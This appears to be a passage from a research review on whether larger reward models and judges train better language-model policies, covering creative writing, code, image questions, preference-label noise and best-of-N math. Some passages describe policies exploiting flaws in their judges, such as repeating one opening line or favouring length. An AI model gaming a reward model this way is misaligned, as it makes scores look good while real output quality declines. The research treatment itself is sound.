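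There are signs that it didn't carry over completely. With a 4B policy and a 4B Answer-Only judge, 94 per cent of the stories from the highest-rated checkpoint began with the same opening line. Gold compared stories two at a time, so it could not detect this repetition, which would be obvious to anyone who read several of the stories.

### Better judges that trained worse policies

The Thinking judges agreed with Gold more often than the Answer-Only judges at every size, but they usually did worse as trainers. Raychev and colleagues compared the two kinds in eight combinations of policy and judge size, and the Answer-Only judge produced the higher peak rating in seven. The average lead was 126 points. The exception was the smallest policy (0.6B) with a 4B judge.

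The lead was clearly above zero in five of the eight cases when the team resampled the recorded comparisons. This resampling does not account for variation between training runs.

Policies with Thinking judges also lost more of their gains, falling by an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for the others. In one experiment with a 4B policy and a 4B Thinking judge, Gold's rating of the policy fell from 803 to 501 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating from the judge's own comparisons rose from 1808 to 1972.

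Even for a single judge, higher accuracy did not always produce a better policy. The team saved a 4B Thinking judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version from step 250 produced a better policy than the version from step 300, although it agreed with Gold on fewer pairs (79.2 per cent against 82.3 per cent).

The Answer-Only judges learned by imitating Gold's verdicts, while the Thinking judges learned through GRPO, so these results do not show that reasoning makes a judge a bad trainer. Gold is also an Answer-Only model from the same family and might share some preferences with the Answer-Only judges.

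Raychev and colleagues also used a second judge, Qwen3-235B, which had no part in the training, to compare stories from the best checkpoints of each kind. The Answer-Only policies won 17 of 40 comparisons between policies trained with 4B judges and 25 of 40 between those trained with 14B judges. They won 42 of 80 in total, with a 95 per cent interval of 42 to 63 per cent, which the team calls inconclusive.

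The result is inconclusive, and it falls short of what Gold's ratings predict. Gold rated the Answer-Only policies 135 and 269 Elo points higher in these two settings, which should produce about 60 wins in 80. The second judge evidently found a smaller difference between the stories than Gold did. It was also used only to compare the two kinds of judge, so the gain from a larger judge has no independent confirmation.

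### Programming and the value of specialised training

Programming allows a stricter test, because running a program shows whether it works. In *CODESCALER*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models of 1.7B, 4B and 8B parameters to predict this without running the program. They first trained an 8B Qwen3 policy on 24,000 programming problems with real tests and kept the programs it wrote during training. In each pair used to train the reward models, the preferred program had passed every test and the rejected one had failed at least one.

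They then started again from the untrained 8B policy and ran GRPO on the same problems with each reward model. The table gives the average over four programming benchmarks, all graded by running the programs.

| Source of reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 25.0 |
| Skywork, a general 8B reward model | 29.3 |
| AceCodeRM, an earlier 7B reward model for code | 33.2 |
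| CodeScaler 1.7B | 35.4 |
| CodeScaler 4B | 37.2 |
| CodeScaler 8B | 38.6 |
| Running the real tests | 37.0 |

Each increase in size helped, for a total gain of 3.2 points from 1.7B to 8B. Training with the 1.7B reward model gave worse results than training with the real tests, but the 8B model gave slightly better ones. Zhu and colleagues attribute the advantage over tests to the reward model's finer scores, since a test run gives only a pass or a fail.

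Specialised training had a larger effect than model size. The 1.7B CodeScaler model beat the general reward model by 6.1 points at about a fifth of its size. Part of this lead came from two safeguards that the general model lacked. Programs with invalid syntax received a reward of zero, and a transformation kept the reward for every valid program above zero. When Zhu and colleagues gave the general model the same safeguards, its average rose to 32.0. This reduced CodeScaler's lead to 3.4 points, still slightly more than the gain from 1.7B to 8B.

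The general model did no worse than the CodeScaler models on the usual tests. It scored 41.2 at picking the best of eight programs, compared with 38.2 for the 1.7B CodeScaler model and 39.8 for the 4B. It also beat the 1.7B model on RM-Bench, a reward model benchmark, by 81.5 to 78.8. Yet training with either CodeScaler model produced much better policies, even after accounting for the safeguards.

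One likely reason is that CodeScaler was trained on programs written by the same kind of policy for the same problems, so its training pairs resembled the programs it later scored. The quality of the tests mattered too. Zhu and colleagues built another version of the reward model using problems with machine-written tests. A policy trained with this version scored between 0.7 and 4.4 points lower on three benchmarks than one trained with the original.

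In the creative writing study, training the judge for its task also raised the policy's peak rating more than enlarging the judge did. For a 4B policy with a 4B Answer-Only judge, training the judge on Gold's labels raised the peak by 485, from 476 to 961. Enlarging an already trained judge from 4B to 14B raised it by 231. The two differences come from separate sets of comparisons, so their sizes are only roughly comparable.

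### Judges that know the right answer

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools Always Beneficial?*, found that a judge needs more than a little ability even when it is given the correct answer. They studied AutoTool, a model that answers questions about images and can zoom in on a detail. The reward came partly from fixed rules and partly from a language model that checked whether AutoTool's answer meant the same as the correct one.

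The policy was the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that accepts images as well as text. The team trained it using Qwen2.5-Instruct models of four sizes as judges, without fine-tuning the judges. The benchmarks, V* and two versions of HRbench, contain questions about small details and spatial relations in very large images.

| Judge | V* | HRbench 4K | HRbench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 69.1 | 69.6 | 63.0 |
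| 7B | 80.1 | 73.1 | 68.0 |
| 14B | 85.9 | 75.1 | 72.1 |
| 32B | 88.0 | 76.0 | 73.3 |
| 72B | 90.1 | 76.9 | 74.0 |

All three scores rose at every step, but more than half of each gain came from the step from 7B to 14B. On V*, which has 191 questions, the scores with the 7B and 72B judges differ by 19 questions, nearly three standard errors if the scores were independent. The scores with the 14B and 72B judges differ by 4.2 points, or 8 questions, which could be due to chance.

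According to Ma and colleagues, larger judges helped because smaller ones give noisier scores to open-ended answers. The reward design probably made such errors more harmful. A correct answer earned one reward for accuracy and another for using the zoom tool properly, while a wrong answer after zooming brought a penalty. A scoring error therefore distorted what the policy learned about both the answer and the tool.

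There is some reason for caution with these figures because another table in the same appendix, for a 3B version of AutoTool, repeats scores from the table for the 7B version. This is presumably a copying error, and it does not directly affect the comparison of judges.

*RANGER* (2026) compares three language models as judges that score the paths an agent finds through a graph of linked information. With an 8B judge, the agent did worse than an existing baseline. A 24B judge gave much better results, and a 128B judge improved on those only marginally. The 8B judge scored most generously and the 128B judge most strictly. All three are Mistral models, but they come from different model lines, so they differ in more than size.

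For image generation, *PromptEcho* (2026) compares rewards from 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, using the same training data and settings. On a test of how well pictures match detailed descriptions, the net advantage in win rate was 18.3 percentage points with the smaller reward model and 26.8 with the larger. Training with the larger one also gave better scores on three of four public benchmarks. The GenEval score rose from 0.77 to 0.82, and the other two gains were about one point each on a 100-point scale.

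### What could explain the disagreement

| Domain | Study | Reward model sizes | Policy | Source of reward | Grader | Change from smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Wang and colleagues | 7B to 72B | 7B, already trained on mathematics and code | Scalar model, mostly human preferences | GPT-4 Turbo, with style control | Highest with 72B, published as a graph |
| Mathematics | Wang and colleagues | 7B to 72B | Same | Same | Known answers | About +3 points |
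| Code | Wang and colleagues | 7B to 72B | Same | Same | Tests | Within 1 point |
| Code | Zhu and colleagues | 1.7B to 8B | 8B base model | Scalar model, labels from tests | Tests | +3.2 points |
| Creative writing | Raychev and colleagues | 4B to 14B (of 0.6B to 14B tested) | 4B | Generative model, labels from Gold | Gold | +163 Elo (Answer-Only), about +111 (Thinking) |
| Questions about images | Ma and colleagues | 7B to 72B | 7B | Language model comparing with a known answer, plus rules | Known answers | +10.0, +3.8 and +6.0 points |
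| Graph retrieval | *RANGER* | 8B to 128B | Retrieval agent | Language model as judge | Language model | Large up to 24B, then marginal |
| Image generation | *PromptEcho* | 8B and 32B | Z-Image | Vision-language model | Win rate and public benchmarks | +8.5 points in net win rate |

Differences in training may explain why the two results for code seem to conflict. Nvidia's policy had already learned programming from real tests, and its RLHF recipe excluded competitive programming prompts, so a better reward model had little chance to improve its code. Zhu and colleagues started from a base model and trained it only on programming, with a reward model made for that purpose.

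Chat results may depend heavily on the grader. Nvidia's 7B reward model looked much worse once style control removed the benefit of long answers. A chat benchmark without this correction could hide the advantage of a larger reward model or even reverse it. This might partly explain why Hou and colleagues' smaller reward model did better on AlignBench, if that benchmark's grader favours long answers.

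Using the same model to label the preference data and grade the outputs could also inflate the gains, most obviously in creative writing. But GPT-4 did both in Ivison and colleagues' UltraFeedback experiments, and the larger reward model raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by less than a point, so the overlap is evidently not enough to produce a large gain.

Cleaner labels, which may have contributed to Hou and colleagues' results, are another possible explanation for these gains. Labels from test results or Gold follow a consistent rule, while those from votes or human preferences often contradict one another. This explanation fits Nvidia's gain in chat less well, because people provided most of the labels.

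The range of sizes tested probably explains some of the difference. In *RANGER* and the AutoTool experiments, most of the gain came from replacing the smallest judge, while both 2024 teams started at 9B or above in their main comparisons. In the creative writing study, policies kept improving with Answer-Only judges up to 14B, but with Thinking judges the gains stopped at 8B. Parameter counts are also a poor guide to judging ability across model generations. A 4B Qwen3 model from 2025 may well judge better than a 13B Llama 2 model from 2023.

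The training also differed. Ivison and colleagues' runs were short and kept a KL penalty throughout. Nvidia's standard recipe and Ma and colleagues' training had no KL penalty, and Nvidia trained its final models for around 800 steps. Longer, less constrained training gives a policy more opportunity to exploit the faults of a small reward model, such as a bias toward long answers. A larger reward model could then help mainly by staying reliable for longer, which a short, constrained run would hardly reveal.

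## What size adds to a reward model's judgement, by kind of task

Most of the studies so far compared reward models through the policies they trained, so their results mix the reward model's judgement with the effects of training. Testing a reward model on labelled pairs of answers measures its judgement alone. On these pairs, increasing the model's size tends to improve accuracy more when one answer is demonstrably wrong than when the label records a personal preference. Some of that difference arises because frequent errors in the preference labels hide part of the real improvement.

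### Early measurements

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained seven reward models at Anthropic, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Their fine-tuning data came from crowdworkers, who chatted with a language model and picked the better of two replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data, pairwise accuracy roughly followed this formula:

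accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 · log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 · log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters and D is the size of the fine-tuning set. A 100B reward model fine-tuned on 80,000 pairs would therefore reach about 72 per cent.

The formula does not specify the base of the logarithm. If it is natural, ten times the parameters add 0.007 × 2.30, or 1.6 points, and ten times the data add 3.5 points. If it is base 10, the gains are 0.7 and 1.5 points. With either base, a reward model would need about 140 times the parameters to match the effect of ten times the data.

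The formula does not fit all preference data. When Bai and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons of summaries, accuracy changed abruptly between 200 million and 13 billion parameters. They suggest this may be because a 6B model had written the summaries.

Larger reward models were also better at learning two standards at once. The team trained reward models on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness pairs and varied the weight of the harmlessness pairs. Raising that weight from 1 to 10 increased the error rate on helpfulness by 7.4 per cent for the smallest model and 1.5 per cent for the largest.

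In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) also found that size made little difference. They studied why RLHF makes answers longer, mostly using 7B Llama models, and trained 13B reward models as a check. Accuracy rose only slightly, in one case from 80 to 81.2 per cent, and the researchers concluded that size was not the main bottleneck. The 13B models were based on Llama 2 instead of Llama, so the gain may not come from size alone.

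Changing the training data improved one of their 7B reward models at least as much. The team added pairs made up of a relevant answer and a good answer to a different question. Accuracy on technical questions from Stack Exchange rose from 70 to 72.6 per cent, and the correlation between reward and answer length fell from 0.55 to 0.37. On their other two data sets, accuracy rose by a point or stayed the same, but the correlation with length fell on both.

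### Fifteen million pairs from forum votes

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) worked on a much larger scale, with about 15 million preference pairs that they built from Stack Exchange. (This team, from Alibaba's Qwen group and Fudan University, is separate from the Nvidia team whose first author is also named Wang.) Each pair was two replies to the same question, with the one that had more net votes counted as preferred.

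The team trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5B, 7B and 72B parameters on these pairs, using each pair only once. During training, they measured the loss on pairs from other sources. They sorted the main tests into three kinds.

| Kind of test | The rejected answer | Loss as training continued |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3 tests) | Looks good but contains a factual error, misses the question or is incomplete | Fell at all three sizes |
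| Objective (6 tests on code, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions) | Fails a check against a known result | 1.5B: no improvement on any test. 7B: fell slightly on two tests and rose on some harder ones. 72B: fell on all six |
| Subjective (3 tests) | A person or GPT-4 liked it less | Soon levelled off or rose at all three sizes |

The objective tests give the clearest evidence that size matters. All three models were trained on the same votes, but only the 72B model learned to recognise correct answers across all the tests. One plausible reason is that a larger model starts with more knowledge of science and programming. If correct replies tend to win votes, it can use that knowledge to learn to reward correctness, whereas a model that can't identify the correct reply has to predict the votes from other features of the replies.

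These trends describe the effect of more training pairs at each size, not the effect of size itself. On subjective tests, the 7B and 72B models were about equal, and the 1.5B model differed clearly from both.

The loss can also rise without the model ordering more pairs wrongly. Suppose a reward model orders 70 per cent of test pairs as the labels do, and its two scores always differ by 1. Its average loss is 0.61. If training widens every gap to 3 without changing the order, accuracy stays at 70 per cent but the loss rises to 0.95, because the loss function penalises confident mistakes heavily. A test with many doubtful labels can therefore make a more confident model look worse.

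Safety tests gave mixed results. On one harmlessness test, as training continued, the loss fell for the 1.5B model, levelled off for the 7B model and rose for the 72B model. Wang and colleagues suspect that further training made the reward model too strict about requests that only sound harmful, such as questions about weapons in a game.

### Separating style from content

Wang and colleagues suspected that the subjective tests partly rewarded style, so they corrected for it. They measured four features of each answer: its length and its numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. They then replaced the difference between the two reward scores with a combined score:

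R = α · (difference in reward) + β · (difference in style)

The weight α and the set of weights β, one for each feature, are those that best predict the test's own labels. With the correction, every reward model's predictions can draw on style to the same extent, so the remaining differences mostly reflect how well the models judge content.

The correction hardly changed the results on HelpSteer2, where trained annotators had followed detailed guidelines, but it made a large difference on votes from Chatbot Arena and labels from GPT-4. After the correction, the 72B model did better than the 7B model on HelpSteer2 and the Chatbot Arena votes, and slightly worse on the GPT-4 labels. Size had therefore seemed not to help partly because of how the tests treated style. However, the loss still did not fall with more training pairs, and Wang and colleagues leave that question open.

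The 72B model lost more from uncorrected tests because it relied less on style. On held-out Stack Exchange pairs, the reward models favoured longer replies more strongly than the voters did, but this gap shrank with model size and training. Early in training, a reward model correctly ranked 82 per cent of the pairs in which the longer reply had won and 57 per cent of those in which the shorter reply had won. Nearly all later improvement came from the second group.

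The same pattern appeared when the team used the reward models to choose the best of 256 answers from a 7B policy. The 72B reward model chose shorter answers than the 7B reward model. Its choices scored clearly higher on ArenaHard with or without style control, but on AlpacaEval the advantage appeared only after correcting for length. ArenaHard's grader is explicitly told to value concise answers, while AlpacaEval's is told only to pick the output that is best from a human perspective.

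### The gain from 7B to 72B after the same fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned 7B and 72B models on three standard preference sets: HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (about 100,000) and RLHFlow (about 800,000). They did this with and without forum training first, and reported accuracies with style control. The table shows the 72B model's gain over the 7B model, in points, averaged over the tests of each kind. The first number in each cell is without forum training and the second is with it.

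| Kind of test | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback | RLHFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective (8 tests) | +2.4, +5.0 | +4.1, +5.3 | +5.7, +4.9 |
| Adversarial (3 tests) | +3.5, +2.2 | +4.2, +2.2 | +3.6, +1.9 |
| Subjective (3 tests) | +1.9, +1.7 | +1.2, +1.7 | +1.0, +1.3 |
| Safety (4 tests) | +0.8, −0.4 | +0.8, +0.6 | +0.6, −1.2 |

Larger reward models improved most on objective tests in four of the six comparisons, but they did not reliably improve on safety. On the harmlessness test where the loss had risen, the 72B model was less accurate than the 7B model in all six comparisons.

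Within the objective tests, the most consistent large gain was in knowledge. The 72B model was 6.7 to 11.1 points more accurate on answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gains in mathematics were less consistent. On one set of MATH solutions, the difference ranged from −1.1 to +1.0 points without forum training and from about 3 to 5.5 points with it. On another set of mathematics pairs, the gains without forum training ranged from 1.6 to 11.3 points. The trained policies of 2024 improved most reliably in mathematics and other reasoning, but these tests do not show that size improves a reward model's judgement most in mathematics.

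On the Chatbot Arena votes, the gains ranged from 1.4 to 3.1 points. For the same increase in size, Bai and colleagues' formula predicts 1.6 points if its logarithms are natural and 0.7 if they are base 10. The newer Arena gains fit the natural-log version better, although they come from very different models and data than Bai and colleagues used.

Each cell in the table comes from one training run per size, so small differences between cells mean little. The order of objective, subjective and safety tests is more convincing because it holds in all six comparisons.

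### How labelling errors hide improvement

A subjective test can also understate improvement because its labels are sometimes wrong. Suppose that the label matches the true preference with probability q, and the reward model does so with probability a. If their errors are independent, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

This equals (1 − q) + a(2q − 1). The measured gain is therefore the true gain times 2q − 1, and even a perfect reward model can't score above q.

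| Labels that match the true preference | Measured accuracy when a = 0.9 | Measured accuracy when a = 1.0 | Visible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 60.4% | 63.0% | 2.6 points |
| 70% | 66.0% | 70.0% | 4.0 points |
| 80% | 74.0% | 80.0% | 6.0 points |
| 98% | 88.4% | 98.0% | 9.6 points |

The true gain is 10 points in every row. Noisy labels also make it harder to detect. Measuring the gain with the same statistical confidence takes about twenty times as many pairs when 70 per cent of the labels are correct as when 98 per cent are.

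This could explain much of the contrast between objective tests and human votes. The six objective gains in the fine-tuning comparison average 4.6 points. If Chatbot Arena votes matched the true preference 70 per cent of the time, a gain of 4.6 points would appear as 1.8, close to the 2.0 average of the six gains measured on those votes. The 70 per cent is an assumption, but the calculation shows that size could improve judgements of chat as much as objective judgements, despite the smaller gain on votes.

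Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63 per cent of a sample of pairs, which suggests how noisy preference labels can be. If the researchers were always right, q would be 0.63. If both groups were equally reliable and made independent errors, their agreement would be q² + (1 − q)², which gives q ≈ 0.76. With that value of q, a reward model with a measured accuracy of 72 per cent would match the true preference about 93 per cent of the time. This is only a rough illustration, since the sample had about 320 pairs and seems to have been harder than average.

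Wang and colleagues give an example of a wrong label from the Chatbot Arena votes. The question was whether a + c must divide b + d whenever a divides b and c divides d. The voter preferred an answer that claimed to prove this. The rejected answer correctly disproved it: 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13. Their reward model scored the correct answer higher, which counted as an error on the test.

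The formula fails if the reward model and the labellers make the same mistakes. A reward model that has learned to favour long answers will agree with a labeller who wrongly chose an answer for its length, and its measured accuracy can then exceed q. These shared errors are not random, so more data from the same labellers does not remove them.

### Errors in the training labels

Random errors in the training labels do less lasting harm. If 70 of 100 labels on similar pairs are right, they outweigh the 30 wrong ones, and a reward model can learn the right preference from enough examples. As a rule of thumb, the number of pairs needed is proportional to 1/(2q − 1)², where q is the fraction of labels that are correct. With 70 per cent correct labels, the model needs about six times as many pairs as with perfect labels.

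A reward model can therefore become more reliable than the individual labels it learned from. In the sample of 320 pairs, Bai and colleagues' largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although the team fine-tuned it on crowdworkers' choices. Some of this advantage may come from its earlier training on comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia.

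Hou and colleagues suggested that their chat results were weak because a larger reward model fits more of the noise in its data. Ivison and colleagues similarly suspected that Stack Exchange votes had harmed their 70B reward model. But in Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on such votes before fine-tuning raised the 72B model's objective accuracy in all three cases, by 5.2 points with HelpSteer2, 3.3 with UltraFeedback and 0.8 with RLHFlow. The 7B model gained less than the 72B model with HelpSteer2 (2.6 points) and UltraFeedback (2.1), but more with RLHFlow (1.6).

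Training on forum votes evidently does not harm large reward models in general. But Wang and colleagues used far more pairs than Ivison and colleagues, trained on each pair only once, and fine-tuned on other data afterwards, so the votes might still have done harm in a small mixture.

To find out how noisy the votes were, the team used an existing 72B reward model as a filter. They removed every pair in which it scored the preferred answer lower than the other, then trained a 7B model on the rest. With data from the question-and-answer site Quora, filtering raised the RewardBench score from 69.0 to 85.4. With Stack Exchange data, the score rose only from 84.4 to 84.9, which suggests that those votes were already fairly clean.

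The team also trained a model on the pairs that the filter had rejected. It scored between 16 and 20 per cent on RewardBench, compared with the 50 per cent or so expected from random labels, so it had learned to prefer the wrong answers quite consistently. Wang and colleagues see the rejected pairs as evidence of genuine disagreement between people and argue against removing them. But ordinary labelling errors would give the same result, because the filter rejects every pair whose label contradicts the 72B model, whatever the reason.

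### More parameters or better data

The fine-tuning results let us directly compare enlarging a reward model with changing its training data. Each row below shows the average gain, in points, over a 7B model fine-tuned only on UltraFeedback.

| Change | Objective | Adversarial | Subjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a 72B model | +4.1 | +4.2 | +1.2 |
| Fine-tune on RLHFlow instead | +4.4 | +2.5 | +1.3 |
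| Train on forum votes first | +2.1 | +1.4 | +0.3 |

On objective and subjective tests, changing the fine-tuning data helped about as much as making the model ten times larger. The 7B model trained on RLHFlow averaged 72.4 on the objective tests, compared with 72.2 for the 72B model trained on UltraFeedback. For detecting planted flaws, making the model larger helped more than changing the data. RLHFlow is larger than UltraFeedback and comes from different sources, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the amount of data from that of its quality.

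The source of the preference pairs matters as well as their number. When Wang and colleagues trained the same 7B model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums, it scored 69.0 on RewardBench with Quora data, 77.0 with Reddit data and 84.4 with Stack Exchange data. A model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics questions scored 83.3, so wide coverage of topics mattered less than the source of the votes.

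Better data and greater size can also reinforce each other. Switching from UltraFeedback to RLHFlow raised the objective average by 5.9 points for the 72B model and 4.4 points for the 7B model. A lab that has already improved its data may therefore still gain from a larger reward model.

*Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a wider comparison of reward models, using their average scores on five benchmarks. Skywork-Reward-v0.2, a scalar 8B model trained on 44,000 pairs, scored 76.5. FARE-8B, a generative model trained on 2.5 million examples, scored 75.9. DeepSeek-GRM-16B, with twice as many parameters and more than a million training examples, scored 65.2. Neither parameter count nor the number of training examples predicted the order, but the models differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

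### Repeated verdicts and different kinds of reasoning

A generative reward model can judge the same pair several times and take the majority verdict. If its errors are random, so that each verdict is independently right 70 per cent of the time, a majority of five is right about 84 per cent of the time. Voting doesn't help a judge that is always right about the same 70 pairs in 100 and always wrong about the other 30, because correcting consistent errors requires a better judge. DeepSeek-GRM's developers designed it for repeated sampling, so a comparison based on single verdicts would understate what it can do.

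Zhang and colleagues tested whether the kind of reasoning also matters. They trained 8B generative reward models from Qwen3-8B-Base to reason in two ways. In breadth reasoning, the model compares the answers on many criteria, such as accuracy, tone and clarity. In depth reasoning, it solves the problem itself, then uses its solution to judge the answers on a few criteria.

In one example, a user asked in Japanese about Afghanistan, and one of the two answers was in English. The breadth judge noticed the wrong language, while the depth judge focused on the historical content and chose the English answer. On a chemistry question, the depth judge worked out the correct reaction, while the breadth judge chose a wrong answer that discussed more of the options.

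The team first trained each model on 9,000 example judgements, then used GRPO on 21,000 labelled pairs, rewarding only correct verdicts. The mixed model learned to use breadth reasoning for questions of preference and depth reasoning for questions with a correct answer. Each cell gives accuracy before and after GRPO.

| Reasoning | Preference | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2 → 68.9 | 72.2 → 76.4 |
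| Breadth only | 69.3 → 71.0 | 70.2 → 71.5 |
| Depth only | 65.9 → 71.0 | 72.8 → 77.7 |
| Mixed | 70.0 → 72.6 | 73.5 → 78.7 |

Before GRPO, each specialised style helped on its own kind of task and hurt on the other. After GRPO, the depth-only model matched the breadth-only one at judging preferences and was 6.2 points better at judging correctness. The mixed model was the most accurate on both, and the case for using breadth reasoning on preferences now depends on that result.

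The final mixed model was 3.7 points more accurate than the ordinary one on preferences and 2.3 points more accurate on correctness. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, making the reward model ten times larger added 1.0 to 1.9 points on subjective tests and 2.4 to 5.7 on objective ones. The two studies share many benchmarks but group and score them differently, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that better reasoning can help at least as much as size on preferences, while size is at least as useful for correctness.

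Adding reasoning to a reward model can take less computation than making it larger. The mixed model writes about 730 tokens per judgement. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so for two answers of 500 tokens each, an 8B judge that reads both and then writes its reasoning needs about a fifth of the computation of a 72B scalar model that only reads them. However, writing is slower than reading because the model produces tokens one at a time.

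Reward models of similar size can differ widely in how well they judge mathematics. When Zhang and colleagues had reward models choose among ten solutions to each MATH problem from an 8B policy, the mixed model chose correctly 43.2 per cent of the time. FARE-8B, which has about as many parameters and was trained on far more data, did so 35.2 per cent of the time.

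## Why better judgement turns into better mathematics

In the *WorldPM* experiments, a larger reward model helped more consistently with judging knowledge than with judging mathematics. In trained policies, however, larger reward models have often raised mathematics scores without reliably raising scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge. How much a policy gains from better judgement also depends on how often it already answers correctly, and on whether what it learns from one question helps it answer others.

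### Choosing the better of two answers

Suppose a policy answers a question correctly with probability p, its pass rate, and writes two independent answers. Both are correct with probability p², and exactly one is correct with probability 2p(1 − p). The reward model's choice matters only when exactly one is correct, and it then scores the correct answer higher with probability a, its accuracy. Keeping the answer with the higher score therefore succeeds with probability

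p² + 2p(1 − p)a

Subtracting the original pass rate gives the gain:

p² + 2p(1 − p)a − p = p(1 − p)(2a − 1)

A reward model that guesses has a = 0.5 and adds nothing. The table gives the gain in percentage points for better ones.

| Pass rate | a = 0.6 | a = 0.8 | a = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 0.46 | 5.0 | 14.9 | 24.8 |
| 0.90 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 9.0 |

The middle row matches the policy that Ivison and colleagues trained, which scored 46.0 on GSM8K before PPO. At that pass rate, each extra point of accuracy adds about half a point of success, which is close to the maximum. At a pass rate of 0.02, it adds 0.04 points.

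On objective tests in the *WorldPM* comparisons, the 72B reward models were on average 4.6 points more accurate than the 7B ones. At a pass rate of 0.46, the formula gives a gain of 2.3 points from this difference, and the four GSM8K comparisons by Ivison and colleagues showed an average gain of 2.25 points. The figures come from different models, so the close match is partly luck, but it suggests that gains of a few points are about what to expect.

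The calculation ignores differences in pass rates between questions, which shrink the gain. Suppose the policy always solves 36 per cent of the questions, never solves 44 per cent, and solves the other 20 per cent half the time. Its average is still 46 per cent, but only the last group can improve, and with a = 0.8 the gain falls from 15 points to 3. The calculation also ignores that a reward model may misjudge the same question every time, and that it may be less accurate on the policy's own answers than on benchmark pairs.

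Training a policy is also harder than selecting an answer. PPO only shifts probabilities, the KL penalty limits the shift, and the benchmark contains new questions. But training repeats the choice many times. If the policy gained the full benefit of selection in each round and a stayed at 0.8, its pass rate would rise from 0.02 to above 0.5 after eight rounds.

Real training can stall much sooner. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had Qwen1.5 models check their own GSM8K answers, then fine-tuned the models on the answers that passed. The checks stopped adding much accuracy after two or three rounds, at every size from 7B to 72B.

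### Correct answers within the policy's reach

Four things might explain why a better reward model improves mathematical performance: the policy can already write correct solutions, checking a solution is easier than producing one, a large reward model can solve the problem itself, and the benchmark measures the same thing as the reward.

When Ivison and colleagues used a 70B reward model to choose among 16 answers to each GSM8K question, the score rose from 46 to 67 per cent, so the policy must have written at least one correct answer to two thirds of the questions.

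Song and colleagues show in their main experiments that this is not enough. They had each base model write 128 answers per question, then prompted it to check its own answers. They define the generation-verification gap as the accuracy of the answers that pass the check minus the accuracy of all the answers. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2 models, with the gap in brackets.

| Task | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
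|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 26.2 (+3.4) | 48.8 (+5.3) | 76.4 (+4.7) | 81.7 (+2.4) |
| Natural Questions (trivia) | 6.5 (−0.1) | 13.9 (0.0) | 29.1 (+0.8) | 41.5 (+0.3) |
| Sudoku on a 4 × 4 grid | 0.7 (−0.1) | 0.6 (0.0) | 2.1 (−0.1) | 8.8 (+17.0) |

For GSM8K and Natural Questions, the team kept the 20% of answers that the model rated most likely to be correct. For Sudoku, the model reasoned before judging an answer.

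The 72B model solved fewer than 9 per cent of the Sudoku puzzles, but checking nearly tripled its accuracy. A low pass rate matters less with 128 answers than with two, because a rare correct answer has more chances to appear. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B make a closer comparison, since they solved almost the same share of the puzzles, 1.6 and 1.7 per cent. Checking lowered Llama 3's accuracy by 0.8 points and raised Llama 3.1's by 5.5, so the difference must come mainly from how well the models recognised correct answers.

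### Checking against producing

Sudoku is a standard example of a task that is easier to check than to solve. Anyone can check a finished grid by looking for repeated numbers, while the time needed to solve the general puzzle appears to grow exponentially with its size. Yet most of the models that Song and colleagues tested couldn't use this advantage, which shows that a task can be easy to check in principle but too hard for a particular model to check. The team suggests that this is because pretraining data contains many checked mathematics solutions but few checked Sudoku grids.

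Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, used the same idea to explain why online DPO with a reward model beats ordinary DPO on the same preference pairs. A reward model trained on those pairs adds no information to them, and they prove that under idealised conditions both methods lead to the same policy. In their summarisation experiments, however, online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher. They argue that judging summaries well takes a simpler function than writing them well, so a model can learn to judge from fewer examples. Online training then has to search only among policies that score well under a simple reward model.

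Two experiments tested this by removing the difference in difficulty between writing a summary and judging one. In the first, summaries were only two words long, so writing one was nearly as simple as judging one, and the advantage of online training shrank to about 1 point. In the second, online training gave no advantage when summaries were scored with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written reference a summary reproduces in the same order. To judge by this standard, a model has to know the reference, and a policy that knew it could just copy it.

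These results help explain why a reward model is useful at all, but they are evidence against making it larger. In best-of-N, a reward model much larger than the policy did no better than one of the same size, and a much smaller one did almost as well. A small model already makes easy judgements correctly. A larger reward model should help most with judgements that are too hard for a small model but not for a large one.

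Song and colleagues found such a benefit when they paired models of different sizes. Using a stronger model to check the same writer's answers increased the gap. A stronger writer reduced it when the checker stayed the same, because its mistakes were harder to detect. This may help explain why larger policies gained less in Hou and colleagues' study, though they also had less room to improve.

The two studies reached different results on the value of a larger reward model, perhaps because their tasks differed. Swamy and colleagues trained their reward models on human preferences between summaries, and noise in such labels can also hide an improvement.

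### A judge that can solve the problem

A larger reward model is usually trained from a language model that is better at mathematics. If it can work out the answer, it can reject a fluent solution with the wrong result. Zhang and colleagues' generative reward models, for example, judged correctness more accurately when they solved the problem first. A scalar reward model can't write out a solution, but it may still use some of the same knowledge when it scores one.

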